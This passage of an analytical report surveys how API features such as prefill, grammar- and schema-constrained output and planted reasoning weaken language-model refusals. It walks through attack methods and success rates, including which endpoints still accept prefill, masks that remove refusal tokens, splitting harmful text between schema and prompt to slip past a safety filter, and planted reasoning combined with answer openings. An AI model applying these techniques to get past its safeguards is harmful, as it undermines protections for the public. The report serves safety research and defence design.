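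The prefill rule also seems to apply when other companies' clouds host the models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* lists Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry among the platforms that serve Fable 5.2. It describes several differences between these clouds, but none involving prefill. Claude Opus 4.6 also rejected Do's requests on Google's Vertex AI.

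Do's claim that Bedrock as a whole blocks prefill is too broad, because the test covered only DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.1-8B there. AWS's *Anthropic Claude Messages API*, part of the Bedrock documentation, explains how to prefill an answer and have Claude continue from it. Those instructions still apply to the older Claude models but not to the newer ones.

Brůna and colleagues found that Google's native endpoint no longer accepts prefill for Gemini 3, but its OpenAI-compatible endpoint still does. They used the OpenAI-compatible endpoint to test Gemini 3 Flash Preview in a 1,800-case experiment on prefill and reasoning.

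DeepSeek's API continues a partial answer if the caller sends it to a separate beta address and marks it as a prefix. The API currently serves deepseek-flash and deepseek-v4-pro.

Several other companies that host open-weight models also document prefill. Alibaba Cloud's *Specify prefix continuation (Partial mode)* shows how to use it with a Qwen model. Huawei Cloud supports it through two request formats and describes ordinary uses such as completing code and drafting email replies. SiliconFlow offers it for non-reasoning models and for Qwen3 with reasoning turned off, but not for DeepSeek-R1. According to a Nebius customer's feature request, *Ability to continue last message in /chat/completions / prefill response*, callers could continue an answer only through the older plain-text endpoint.

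| Service | Response to an unfinished answer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Chat Completions and Responses | Starts a new turn | Brůna and colleagues, developer forum |
| Anthropic, Claude 4.6 and later | Returns an error | Anthropic's documentation |
| Anthropic, Claude 4.5 and earlier | Continues | Anthropic's documentation |
| Google, Gemini 3, native endpoint | Does not continue | Brůna and colleagues |
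| Google, Gemini 3, OpenAI-compatible endpoint | Continues | Brůna and colleagues |
| DeepSeek, beta address | Continues | DeepSeek's documentation |
| Amazon Bedrock, Claude | Continues on older models, returns an error on newer ones | AWS's and Anthropic's documentation |
| Amazon Bedrock, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.1-8B | Returns an error | Do's test |
| Azure, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Returns no error, probably starts a new turn | Do's test |
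| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen | Continues if the request asks for it | Alibaba Cloud's documentation |
| Huawei Cloud | Continues if the request asks for it | Huawei Cloud's documentation |
| SiliconFlow | Continues on models that are not reasoning | SiliconFlow's documentation |
| Nebius | Continued only on the plain-text endpoint | Customer's request |
| vLLM, Ollama and TGI, self-hosted | Return no error by default; whether they continue depends on the setup | Do's article |

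The entries for Google and Azure are the least certain because they come from outside tests of particular models. A provider can also change its rule on prefill with any new model.

### How a closed control stays open elsewhere

An endpoint is software in front of the model, with its own code for checking requests and turning them into the text the model reads. Blocking prefill in one endpoint's code does not change the model, so the model will still continue a prefilled answer sent through another endpoint unless someone blocks prefill there too.

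Compatibility endpoints are an obvious place for such gaps. They let customers switch providers without rewriting their software, so they have to accept requests in a format that another company designed. The team that maintains one may not know about a restriction on the native endpoint, or may hesitate to break customers' programs by enforcing it. Google has not explained the difference that Brůna and colleagues found, which might be deliberate or an oversight. The researchers reported their results to the affected providers on 20 May 2026.

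Older plain-text endpoints are harder to restrict. A chat endpoint receives separate messages and can check who wrote the last one, but a plain-text endpoint receives a single block of text, which can include the start of an answer for the model to continue. The Nebius customer needed the chat endpoint because only that one accepted images, and asked for prefill there as well. The request shows that leaving prefill out of a chat endpoint does not remove it from the service.

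Bedrock has more request formats than most services. AWS's *API compatibility* describes AWS's own formats and others that imitate OpenAI's and Anthropic's, with support varying by model. According to AWS's *Inference using Converse API*, the Converse format puts the caller's messages into the template that each Meta or Mistral model expects. Customers can also use an older operation, InvokeModel. The paper that reports the probes does not name the format that rejected them, so the result for Llama-3.1-8B may not hold for every way of calling that model.

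Access to prefill can also differ between providers because they retire models at different times. Anthropic has retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its own platforms and has marked Opus 4.5 for retirement, but partner clouds set their own schedules, so a model that accepts prefill may stay available there for longer. The risk is limited because the caller gets an older model.

### Who is responsible

A company that serves its own model controls the whole service, so it is clearly responsible for what its endpoints accept. This applies to OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek on their own APIs, and to Google with Gemini.

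When one company's model runs on another company's cloud, customers may not be able to tell which company imposed a restriction. cormierjohn's *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message* describes a developer who received an error after sending a prefilled request to Claude Opus 4.7 through the data company Databricks. The developer believed Anthropic's own API would accept the request. A Databricks employee agreed, attributed the block to a layer of Databricks's software, and suggested sending such requests directly to Anthropic.

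That advice would have failed, because Anthropic also rejects prefill on Opus 4.7, with the same error message. Databricks may have copied the rule or passed on Anthropic's error, but neither the customer nor the employee knew that the restriction was specific to the model rather than to Databricks. It would be worse for safety if a cloud provider assumed that the developer blocked prefill in the model's own software, while the developer assumed that the cloud provider blocked it. A contract could make one of them responsible for blocking prefill and require tests of every endpoint.

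A company that hosts open-weight models decides for itself whether to offer prefill. Meta has no technical means of stopping a host from offering it on Llama, and the examples from Huawei Cloud and SiliconFlow show that hosts treat it as an ordinary feature. A host that offers prefill can still run an output classifier, keep logs and close accounts.

On a self-hosted server, the operator is responsible for controlling access to prefill. A public chat application does not necessarily expose it. If the application accepts only what users type and adds it to the conversation as a user message, users cannot write the model's part. If it accepts the whole conversation from the user's browser, anyone with some technical skill can change the conversation, including the model's part. Do's advice to check the order of messages is sensible here, provided the application does not need prefill itself.

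Do also claims, wrongly, that rejecting these requests has no effect on normal use. Agent programs sometimes send them by accident. In *Bug*, the thread about Google's Antigravity tool, other customers reported the same failure as the first, and one had lost 500 credits. Treating the text as a finished turn, as OpenAI does, avoids these failures and still lets the model choose its first token, but developers may not notice that their prefill has stopped working. The Databricks customer had this problem with a program that deleted unfinished answers before sending the request, which prevented the errors but broke, without warning, any software that depended on prefill.

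Gateways pass requests to many providers, so a developer using one may not know which company will process a request or what that company's rule on prefill is. LiteLLM's *Pre-fix Assistant Messages* describes one remedy, a function that checks whether a given model supports prefill.

### When the weights are public

Blocking prefill on a hosted open-weight model protects only that service, because an attacker can switch to another host or download the weights. Bedrock rejected all of Do's probes for Llama-3.1-8B. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis tested the same model with open access to prefill and, by Do's account, succeeded on up to 77% of requests.

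Blocking prefill still has some value for very large models. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, and few people own the hardware to run it, so most need a host. Struppek and colleagues ran a compressed version. If every host of such a model blocked prefill, most people could not use the technique on it, but several hosts advertise prefill as a feature. If only one host blocks it, that host mainly protects its own reputation and the users of its customers' applications.

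Attackers who leave a hosted service also avoid its other safeguards. For example, DeepSeek's API has a content filter that can stop an answer. Someone who runs the weights privately can do so without a filter, and no provider sees the requests. A host with good monitoring could therefore reasonably allow prefill and rely on that monitoring. A host with little monitoring has a stronger reason to block prefill.

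Developers of open-weight models can train them to resist prefill, as Struppek and colleagues urge. This would help wherever hosts offer prefill, but it would do less against people who have the weights, because they can also edit the model to remove its refusals or download an already edited version. Without any prefill, harmful requests succeeded 98.3% of the time on an edited version of gpt-oss-120b, 91.6% on an edited version of the non-reasoning Qwen3-Next, and 78.2% on an edited version of the reasoning Qwen3-Next.

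However, editing a model can make its answers worse. Struppek and colleagues had GPT-5.2 compare the most harmful answers from edited models with the most harmful answers obtained by prefill, judging them on clarity, completeness and depth. For gpt-oss-120b, it rated the prefilled answers better in 86.9% of cases, so training that model to resist prefill would hinder even an attacker who has the weights. For the two versions of Qwen3-Next, it rated the edited models' answers better in 85.8% and 92.2% of cases, so losing prefill would barely hinder such an attacker.

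## Structured output as the replacement for prefill

Anthropic now tells developers who used prefill to control the format of an answer to use structured output instead, which makes the whole answer fit a schema the caller supplies. OpenAI, which does not offer prefill, introduced the same control in 2024. Structured output gives developers data in a dependable format, but researchers have used it to get harmful answers from models that usually refuse the same requests.

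### From a schema to an answer

Suppose a recipe website wants a model to label its soups. The schema requires one field, "vegetarian", whose value must be "yes" or "no". The server converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for valid text. These rules require an opening brace, the field's name, a colon, one of the two values and a closing brace.

Before each new token, a program called a completion engine checks every token in the vocabulary, as *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) explains. A token gets a 1 if it would be a valid continuation of the output so far, and a 0 if not. The server multiplies the model's probabilities by this list, called a mask, and rescales the remaining ones so that they add up to 1. If $m_v$ is the mask's value for token *v*, the new probability is

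$$P_G(v \mid p, x_{<t}) = \frac{m_v \, P(v \mid p, x_{<t})}{\sum_{u=1}^{|V|} m_u \, P(u \mid p, x_{<t})}$$

At the start, only the brace is allowed, so its probability becomes 1 regardless of the probability the model gave it. The field's name and the punctuation are fixed in the same way, so the model's own probabilities affect only the value.

Suppose a recipe lists stock without naming the kind. Without the mask, the model would write "unknown" or something similar with probability 0.92, "yes" with 0.06 and "no" with 0.02. The mask removes the 0.92, and dividing the other two probabilities by their sum, 0.08, gives 0.75 for "yes" and 0.25 for "no". The website therefore receives "yes" three times in four, with no sign that the model would usually have answered "unknown". Adding "unknown" to the permitted values would fix this. OpenAI warns that a model may invent values when the input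 is unrelated to the schema, and suggests telling it what to return in that case.

### Formats that leave no room for a refusal

The mask can remove a refusal in the same way as "unknown". Even if a model would open with a refusal 99.9% of the time and with a brace once in a million, the mask raises the brace's probability to 100%. The model can still refuse later in ordinary words if the format includes a free-text field, but not if it only allows a choice from a list of labels.

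*Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* (Zhang, Lu and Li, 2026) tested a format that permits only computer code. The researchers sent ten models 502 requests for malicious programs, both normally and with a standard Python grammar. The method required only an endpoint that accepts a grammar. OpenAI hosted GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, the cloud company Fireworks AI hosted gpt-oss-120b and two MiniMax models, and the researchers ran five older Qwen and Llama models themselves. Another model judged whether each answer was harmful and whether the code did what was requested. It agreed with human judgments on 87% and 85% of a sample of 100, respectively.

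| Models | Measure | No grammar | Python grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five hosted | Harmful answer | 22.0% | 67.4% |
| Five hosted | Code does what was asked | 11.0% | 36.6% |
| Five self-hosted | Harmful answer | 54.9% | 81.8% |
| Five self-hosted | Code does what was asked | 36.6% | 54.6% |

The grammar tripled the attack success rate on the hosted models, although many of the harmful answers would not have worked. GPT-5 resisted better than most. On one of the two benchmarks, its rate rose only from 32.1% to 55.5%, partly because it often wrote a placeholder that does nothing, which amounts to a refusal in code. A caller who writes the grammar can exclude any single form of refusal, and when the researchers excluded this placeholder, the rate reached 70.3%.

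A restrictive format can weaken refusals even without a mask. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Choices Become Risks*, used only prompts that recast harmful requests as multiple-choice questions in which every option was harmful. On 300 such questions in Chinese, the attack success rate against GPT-4o rose from 1.0% for the open question to 31.0% when the model had to choose an option and explain it. The rate for DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 0% to 72.3%, while GPT-5's never exceeded 1.7%. Questions written by other models produced much higher rates, including 82.7% for GPT-5, but some of those questions may have been less clearly harmful.

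Chen and colleagues also found that adding an option to refuse brought the rate close to zero for several of the stronger models. A company that writes its own forms can easily add this option. An attacker will leave it out, so the provider has to supply a way to refuse that the caller cannot remove.

### The schema as unchecked text

A schema contains field names, descriptions and permitted values, all written by the caller. A safety filter that reads only the prompt misses them.

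Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *When Grammar Guides the Attack*, examined this gap in 13 models, using ordinary API access and five standard sets of harmful requests. GPT-4o judged the answers. One of their attacks put the harmful text in the schema. Another split it between the schema and the prompt, so neither part looked harmful alone. The table shows average attack success rates with and without a schema check by Llama Guard 3, a small safety model from Meta.

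| Attack | Models | Schema unchecked | Schema checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the schema | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.8% | 7.9% |
| Divided text | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120b | 94.3–99.5% | 92.7–97.8% |

In the next test, GPT-4o read the prompt and schema together before answering. The divided attack still succeeded 75.8% of the time on GPT-4o, whereas the best check on prompts cut the success rate of a strong prompt-only attack from 96.0% to 26.0%. Detection was even worse when the two parts arrived in separate requests, because the checker examined only one request at a time.

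It is hard to say how much of this success comes from the mask, because the divided attack also disguises the request, and disguises can work without a schema. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues compare the attack with other disguises, but not with the same disguise sent entirely as a prompt. In their case study of Phi-3.5-MoE, requiring JSON roughly halved the probability of a refusal, which suggests that the format has some effect of its own.

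OpenAI already had a separate route for refusals when these tests took place, but GPT-4o and GPT-5 answered anyway. Such a route helps only if the model identifies the request as harmful in time to use it.

Schemas may also make that recognition harder. In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied the schemas that describe tools to an AI agent. Llama 3.1 8B refused 58% of harmful requests in a normal chat but only 3% when it had an agent's instructions and tools. They also measured how well a signal inside the model associated with refusal separated harmful requests from harmless ones. On the AUROC scale, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the agent's instructions and tools lowered the score from 0.927 to 0.740. Rewriting the tool descriptions as plain text raised it to 0.885. Keeping the schema but replacing its words with nonsense gave only 0.776, so most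 of the drop came from the format rather than the tools' meaning.

Pan and colleagues suggest that training on tool use teaches models to treat a schema as a cue to act. Their experiment did not cover output schemas, but these could have the same effect because the model may read them too. Anthropic, for instance, automatically adds a system prompt that explains the required format.

### Proposed defences

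One remedy is to have the model judge the request before the schema can affect its judgment. Pan and colleagues had the model assess each request alongside a plain-text version of the tool descriptions before letting it use the originals. Across four models, refusals of harmful requests rose from 23.8% to 70.6%. The method adds a step to every request, including harmless ones.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues propose looking for warning signs, such as a schema with an unusual amount of fixed text or one that doesn't match the prompt. They also suggest auditing schemas directly. Their results show that an audit stops the crude attack but does little against the divided one.

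In a test of 50 requests on Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers, a training method that disrupts harmful output from inside the network, cut the success rate of the attack with harmful text in the schema from 84% to 32%. Combining that attack with a prompt-based one brought the rate back to 78%. The grammar can weaken this defense by masking the token that ends an answer, so a model that has learned to stop may have to keep writing.

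Zhang, Zhao and colleagues' most direct proposal is to keep certain refusal tokens available under every grammar. In the earlier example, the model refused 99.9% of the time and chose the brace once in a million. Allowing only those two tokens would give the refusal a probability of 99.9999%. The refusal tokens would have to stay available throughout the answer, since a divided request may become recognizable only partway through. They did not test this.

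Zhang, Lu and Li instead trained models to write something harmless when they cannot refuse. Their training data ranked a refusal in words above unrelated, harmless code, and harmless code above harmful code. On Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, this training cut the attack success rate under the Python grammar from 83.1% to 5.6%. Training on refusals alone left it at 77.4%, even though that training worked well when the model could answer in words. Zhang, Lu and Li's method resembles the deflection that Rachidy and colleagues trained as a defence against logit manipulation.

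The defence also held when another model revised the grammar up to ten times to get around it, with no success rate above 12.6%. Its effect on ordinary coding ability varied by model. On two standard tests, the share of problems solved at the first attempt fell by about two percentage points for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and seven for Llama 3 8B, but rose by two for Qwen2.5-7B. All three models are small. An honest user whose request triggers the trained behaviour by mistake would get irrelevant code without an explanation.

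### Refusals and schema limits at OpenAI and Anthropic

Both companies let a refusal override the schema. OpenAI returns refusals in a separate field, so a program can detect them without interpreting the text. If a content filter stops the answer partway, the response carries a different marker and the JSON may be incomplete.

Anthropic marks a refusal with a stop reason, a label that shows why the model stopped writing. The request counts as successful and the customer pays for the tokens, but the output may not match the schema. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, the same label appears, without an explanation, when a classifier interrupts the answer. Developers therefore have to check the label before reading the data. Neither company's guide explains how the server lets a model leave the grammar, so outsiders can't tell whether the model can do so at any point or only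 at the start.

Anthropic's grammar also does not constrain the reasoning text, so the model can consider a request before the format applies. This helps, but the attacks on GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 succeeded even though both models reason.

The limits on schemas seem to have little to do with safety. OpenAI allows up to 5,000 fields, ten levels of nesting and 1,000 listed values. Names and fixed values can total 120,000 characters, or roughly 20,000 words, which leaves plenty of room for harmful material. Anthropic allows 24 optional fields and 16 that accept more than one type, and rejects schemas that refer back to themselves. It says its complexity limits keep schemas from taking too long to convert.

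### Compared with prefill

Prefill and structured output both let a caller determine how an answer begins. A schema can even dictate exact words, because the caller writes the permitted values. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues attribute the success of both techniques to the model's tendency to continue coherently from text already in place.

| | Prefill | Structured output |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the answer affected | The opening | All of it |
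| What the caller supplies | Exact words | Rules, which may include exact words |
| How the model can still refuse | Later in the answer | In a free-text field, or by a route the provider keeps open |
| What the provider can check in advance | The supplied words | The supplied words and the range of outputs they permit |

The last row is the main argument for the replacement, though it is easy to overstate, because a provider could also inspect a prefill before generation starts. But a schema has a formal structure, so software can work out whether it leaves room for free text or forces a particular sentence. The server already has to process the schema before the model can start. Many applications also reuse one schema for thousands of requests, so a provider could review it once and store the result. Anthropic already stores converted schemas for up to 24 hours after their last use, but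 it does so for speed.

### Whether the risk falls or moves

Replacing prefill with structured output probably reduces the risk of casual misuse. A short prefill could work on many different requests, while a simple check catches most attempts to put harmful text in a schema. The provider can also let the model refuse from the first token, whereas a prefill skips the start of the response.

A determined attacker loses much less when structured output replaces prefill. On gpt-oss-120b, the only model in both sets of tests, Struppek and colleagues' most successful type of prefill worked on more than 90% of requests within five tries, and the divided attack averaged 94.7%. The requests and judges differed, so these figures don't show which control is more dangerous, but they give no reason to think that schemas are safer against a determined attacker.

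The effect of the change also depends on what a provider offered before. Developers need structured output for reasons unrelated to prefill, and Anthropic had already introduced it in beta when it withdrew prefill from new models, so the withdrawal removed a route of attack without adding a new one. A provider that adds structured output only to make up for missing prefill replaces one risk with another. The format also matters. OpenAI accepted a Python grammar for GPT-5, but Anthropic accepts schemas for JSON and tool inputs, so the attack that uses a Python grammar would not carry over directly.

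The evidence has large gaps. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues left out Claude because its API did not yet offer schema constraints, and Zhang, Lu and Li also left it out. Both studies predate the GPT-6 models. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues told OpenAI and Google about their attacks in early 2025, but cannot see what either company changed. Neither company has published how often its models refuse when output must follow a schema compared with when it is ordinary text.

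None of these studies compared prefill and structured output on the same model with the same requests and judge. That comparison could be run on Claude Haiku 4.5, which accepts both controls, though not in the same request.

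## Control over a model's reasoning

Callers might also weaken refusals before the answer begins, by writing the model's reasoning or by switching it off. DeepSeek allows both. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI encrypt the reasoning, and each offers some models whose reasoning callers cannot switch off.

### Who can read and write the reasoning

DeepSeek returns the full reasoning as plain text along with the answer. In beta, it also accepts reasoning written by the caller, but only in requests that use its prefill setting.

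DeepSeek's server ignores reasoning from earlier turns in an ordinary conversation. But if a request includes tools, the caller must send back all the earlier reasoning or receive an error, according to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*. An agent program therefore handles the model's reasoning at every step of a task and could presumably alter it, since it is plain text.

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet also returned its full reasoning, but the Claude 4 models return a summary and an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*. A separate model writes the summary, and many recent Claude models omit it unless the caller asks for it, according to Anthropic's *Thinking*. When a caller sends the reasoning back, the server decrypts the copy and checks that Claude produced it. The server ignores any text the caller has added to an empty reasoning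 block. Several recent models may also refuse requests to repeat their reasoning in the answer.

OpenAI shows callers at most a summary of its hosted models' reasoning, citing "safety" in *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*. Anyone who runs OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss can read the raw reasoning. Google's *Thought Signatures* describes encrypted reasoning that callers must return unchanged when Gemini 3 models use tools.

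| Service | Reasoning the caller can read | Reasoning the caller can supply | Can the caller switch it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | All of it | Any text, in beta | Yes |
| Anthropic, current models | A summary or nothing | Only the model's own, encrypted | On some models |
| Google, Gemini 3 and later | A summary or nothing | Only the model's own, encrypted | No |
| OpenAI, hosted models | A summary or nothing | Only the model's own, encrypted | On some models |
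| gpt-oss, self-hosted | All of it | Any text | Yes |

Hiding a model's reasoning keeps users from seeing harmful details that the model may write there before refusing a request. Several models wrote such details before refusing in Struppek and colleagues' tests.

### Planting reasoning in three hosted models

In September 2026, Brůna and colleagues published what they describe as the first controlled test of planted reasoning. They sent 100 harmful requests from AdvBench to three models under six conditions, for a total of 1,800 cases. The test needed only ordinary API access and knowledge of each provider's message format.

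The researchers supplied no opening for the answer, a generic expression of agreement, or an opening tailored to the request. With each of these, they either left the reasoning alone or planted a harmful plan for carrying out the request, for six conditions in total. An older open-weight model that does not refuse wrote the plans, and the researchers ended each with the same sentence to discourage the target model from reasoning further.

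The researchers placed the plan in DeepSeek V4 Flash's reasoning field. Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Claude Haiku 4.5 offer no such field, so the plan went at the start of the answer, between tags like those some models use to mark their reasoning.

DeepSeek V4 Flash also judged the answers, looking only at the text each model had added. It rated a sufficiently harmful answer as a full success, even if the model refused afterwards. It rated an answer as a partial success if it broke off early but contained more than one harmful sentence. The attack success rates in the table include only full successes.

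| Condition | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Planted reasoning alone | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Generic opening | 78% | 19% | 1% |
| Tailored opening | 83% | 56% | 1% |
| Planted reasoning and generic opening | 99% | 65% | 1% |
| Planted reasoning and tailored opening | 97% | 76% | 0% |

Planted reasoning raised the success rate by 14 to 21 percentage points on Gemini and by 20 to 46 points on DeepSeek when combined with an answer opening, but had no measurable effect without one.

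Part of DeepSeek's increase came from answers that would have been partly harmful anyway. With the generic opening alone, 19% of its answers were full successes and 22% were partial successes. Adding planted reasoning changed those shares to 65% and 3%. The combined rate therefore rose from 41% to 68%, a smaller increase than for full successes alone.

Planted reasoning had a small effect on Claude Haiku 4.5. Adding it to the generic opening raised the share of its answers that were partial successes from 2% to 8%.

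### Why the opening mattered more

Brůna and colleagues attribute the result to where the supplied text ends. The planted reasoning ends with a complete sentence, so many tokens could plausibly come next, including those that begin a refusal. If the supplied text is instead the unfinished opening of an answer, it has few natural continuations other than the requested help. In the soup example, almost anything could follow "I have planned the soup", but "To make soup, you'll need a" calls for an ingredient or a pot.

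The explanation also fits Qi and colleagues' finding that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. With planted reasoning, the model generates those tokens itself. However, Brůna and colleagues did not measure the token probabilities, and they list the idea as a question for future work.

Struppek and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, because they succeeded on many models by writing only the start of the reasoning. But they made many attempts per request and counted harmful text in the reasoning as a success, while Brůna and colleagues supplied a finished plan, made one attempt and judged only what came afterwards. Both groups agree that a model can refuse in its answer after harmful reasoning.

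The results for Gemini and Claude are less clearly evidence of control over reasoning. On those models, the planted plan was part of the answer's opening, so the combined conditions may simply have used a longer and more harmful prefill. Length alone cannot explain Gemini's results, since the same plan without an unfinished sentence succeeded only 1% of the time. Sending the plan without the tags would show whether the model treated it as reasoning.

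Claude Haiku 4.5 probably wasn't reasoning when it resisted the attacks. Anthropic does not allow prefill on its older models while reasoning is on, and reasoning is off by default on Haiku 4.5. If so, the resistance must have come from the model's other training or from Anthropic's safeguards around it. Brůna and colleagues suggest that it may reflect an emerging ability in Claude models to detect when someone else has written part of their output.

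### Limits of the experiment

Each condition had 100 requests, so small rates and small differences are uncertain. If planted reasoning alone had a true success rate of 3%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no successes in 100 requests. The gap between 65% and 76% for DeepSeek has a standard error of about six points, so it is only weak evidence that a tailored opening works better once the reasoning is in place.

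All the requests came from AdvBench, which researchers have used since 2023. Developers may have trained newer models on similar requests, so the rates might differ for less familiar requests.

The automatic judge was also one of the tested models. One researcher rated 100 of DeepSeek's answers by hand and gave the same rating as the judge on 92. Nearly all the other ratings differed by only one step. This is reassuring, but the check covered only one condition on one model. The ratings also do not show whether the harmful answers were correct or useful.

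The researchers did not test any OpenAI models. OpenAI's endpoints start a new turn after a supplied answer, so this attack would not work there in the same form. However, the experiment does not show how OpenAI's models would respond if someone found another way to plant the text.

### Anthropic's preserved thinking rule

In August 2026, Anthropic introduced a rule called preserved thinking, which restricts what callers can do with Claude's encrypted reasoning. Anthropic says the rule is meant to prevent distillation, which is training another model on a model's outputs. Before the rule, even though the reasoning was encrypted, a caller could edit the part of the conversation that came before a block of reasoning and get Claude to decrypt the block and print its contents. Anthropic describes such editing as a common technique in large distillation campaigns, some of which use thousands of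 fake accounts.

The server now checks that each block follows the same system prompt, tool list and messages as when Claude wrote it. A change to any of these makes every later block invalid, and the request can fail. According to Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking*, common causes include:

- editing, reordering or removing an earlier message
- inserting a reminder for one turn and then deleting it
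- rebuilding the system prompt or the list of tools
- replacing old messages with a summary while keeping recent reasoning.

These are ordinary techniques in agent programs, which often shorten long conversations to save money, or add tools when a task needs them. Adding new messages at the end is always safe.

The rule applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, but on Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 it applies only to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026. Anthropic started with new accounts because most distillation-related abuse comes from them. The rule also covers accounts on Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, so it avoids the gap between endpoints that Brůna and colleagues found in Google's handling of prefill.

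Anthropic's documentation is inconsistent about whether the check on earlier messages applies to Claude Mythos 5.1. *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* exempts the model, but the troubleshooting guide lists it among those that can return the error.

Developers who manage conversations in their own code need to stop rewriting the history. Anthropic tells them to add new instructions as a later system message and to use its features for shortening conversations and changing tools. Developers who use Claude Code or Anthropic's other ready-made products don't have to change anything.

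Developers who cannot change their programs immediately can have the server drop the invalid reasoning instead of rejecting the request. The model then answers without it, which can use many more output tokens, so Anthropic recommends this only as a temporary fix. Repeating a failed request does not help, because the stored conversation still contains the edit.

If a company sells software to people with their own Anthropic accounts, its own account may be old enough to be exempt from the rule on Claude Fable 5.1 while its newest customers get errors. Anthropic lets developers turn on the check from any account so they can find these errors before release.

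Anthropic also ties reasoning from Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 to the account that produced it. If an unlinked account sends the reasoning block, the server silently drops it. This makes it harder to continue collected conversations after Anthropic bans an account, and it protects private information in leaked transcripts.

Google has a similar but more lenient rule. According to Google Cloud, if a caller changes earlier messages, the system instructions or the tool list, the request still succeeds, but Gemini answers without the reasoning that no longer matches.

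### How preventing copying relates to protecting refusals

Anthropic has to stop callers from reading Claude's reasoning if it wants to prevent copying, and from changing that reasoning if it wants to protect refusals. Encryption partly achieves both. Even before August, a caller could not plant text in Claude's reasoning the way Brůna and colleagues did with DeepSeek, because the server accepted only reasoning that Claude had produced.

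The new rule adds protection against moving genuine reasoning into a different conversation. Without it, someone could place reasoning about a harmless request before the answer to a harmful one. The rule probably adds little to the safety of refusals, because openly harmful reasoning had no measurable effect on its own in the experiment, and all the Claude models covered by the rule reject the answer openings that made such reasoning effective.

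The option to drop reasoning also shows that Anthropic designed the rule to stop callers from copying the model's reasoning. Reasoning that the server has dropped cannot leak, so Anthropic can let the caller edit the rest of the conversation freely. A rule meant to protect refusals would have to block invented turns whether or not the conversation contained reasoning.

Anthropic's one safety argument for preventing distillation is that a rival model could acquire Claude's capabilities without its safeguards. The risk is in how the copied model might behave, unlike weakened refusals, which affect Claude itself. Distillation is also a broader concern than the 2024 log-probability attack, which recovered only one layer of a model and could not reproduce its abilities.

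The two aims could also conflict. For example, Anthropic restricts passing reasoning from its more advanced models to less capable ones with weaker safeguards. If a model refuses a request and the developer has set up a fallback model, the fallback answers without access to the first model's reasoning. It might therefore miss a warning sign that the first model had identified, but it also cannot copy harmful details from that reasoning.

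### Limits on switching reasoning off

Callers have gradually lost the ability to turn off reasoning on Anthropic's most capable models. In the Claude 4.6 to 4.8 models, reasoning was off unless the caller asked for it. In Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, reasoning is always on, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*.

| Claude models | Default | Can the caller turn reasoning off? |
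|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 | Off | Yes |
| Sonnet 5 | On | Yes |
| Opus 5, Haiku 5.5 | On | Only at high effort or below |
| Sonnet 5.5 | On | Only the reasoning before an answer, at high effort or below |
| Opus 5.5, all Fable and Mythos models | On | No |

The effort setting controls how much work the model puts into a response, including its reasoning. It has five levels, and high is the middle one. Callers could turn reasoning off at the two levels above high on Claude Opus 4.8, but they cannot on Claude Opus 5.

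Even when reasoning is permanently on, Anthropic's models decide how much each request needs and can answer simple ones without any. Callers can also reduce the amount of reasoning by lowering the effort setting.

Callers could also get around the rule in Claude Fable 5 by forcing the model to use a tool, because a forced response starts with the tool call and contains no reasoning. Anthropic stopped accepting forced tool use in Fable 5.1, and Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 don't accept it either.

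Reliability is a plausible reason for these limits, particularly in demanding tasks with many tools. Anthropic warns that when reasoning is off, Claude Opus 5 can write a tool call as ordinary text, so the tool never runs, or leave internal tags in its answer. It also reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 can then skip a tool call it needs when it also has to produce JSON. Besides, it would make little sense to request maximum effort while preventing the model from thinking. Anthropic does not say that it imposed the limits for safety.

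This costs developers money and delays responses. Anthropic charges for reasoning as output, even when it returns none of the reasoning text. A company that sorts short messages may prefer an immediate label to a more careful one. It can use Sonnet 5 without reasoning or set a lower effort level on a newer model, but it cannot guarantee that Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.2 will answer immediately.

### Whether reasoning makes refusals stronger

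If reasoning helps models refuse harmful requests, letting users turn it off is a safety risk. The evidence that it helps is mixed, and most of it comes from comparisons that changed other things besides reasoning.

In Struppek and colleagues' tests, gpt-oss-120b resisted harmful openings far better when it could reason before answering. This is the strongest evidence that reasoning helps, but the test without reasoning also moved the opening to the part of the output where prefill is most effective, so the lack of reasoning may explain only part of the difference. The reasoning version of Qwen3-Next also resisted better than the non-reasoning version, but the two are separate models with different training.

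Brůna and colleagues also expected reasoning to help. They consider their results partial support, because DeepSeek V4 Flash, which exposes its reasoning, resisted answer openings better than Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which hides it. This is weak evidence because the models come from different companies and Gemini's API has its safety filters off by default. Exposing the reasoning to callers also has no obvious effect on how well the reasoning works.

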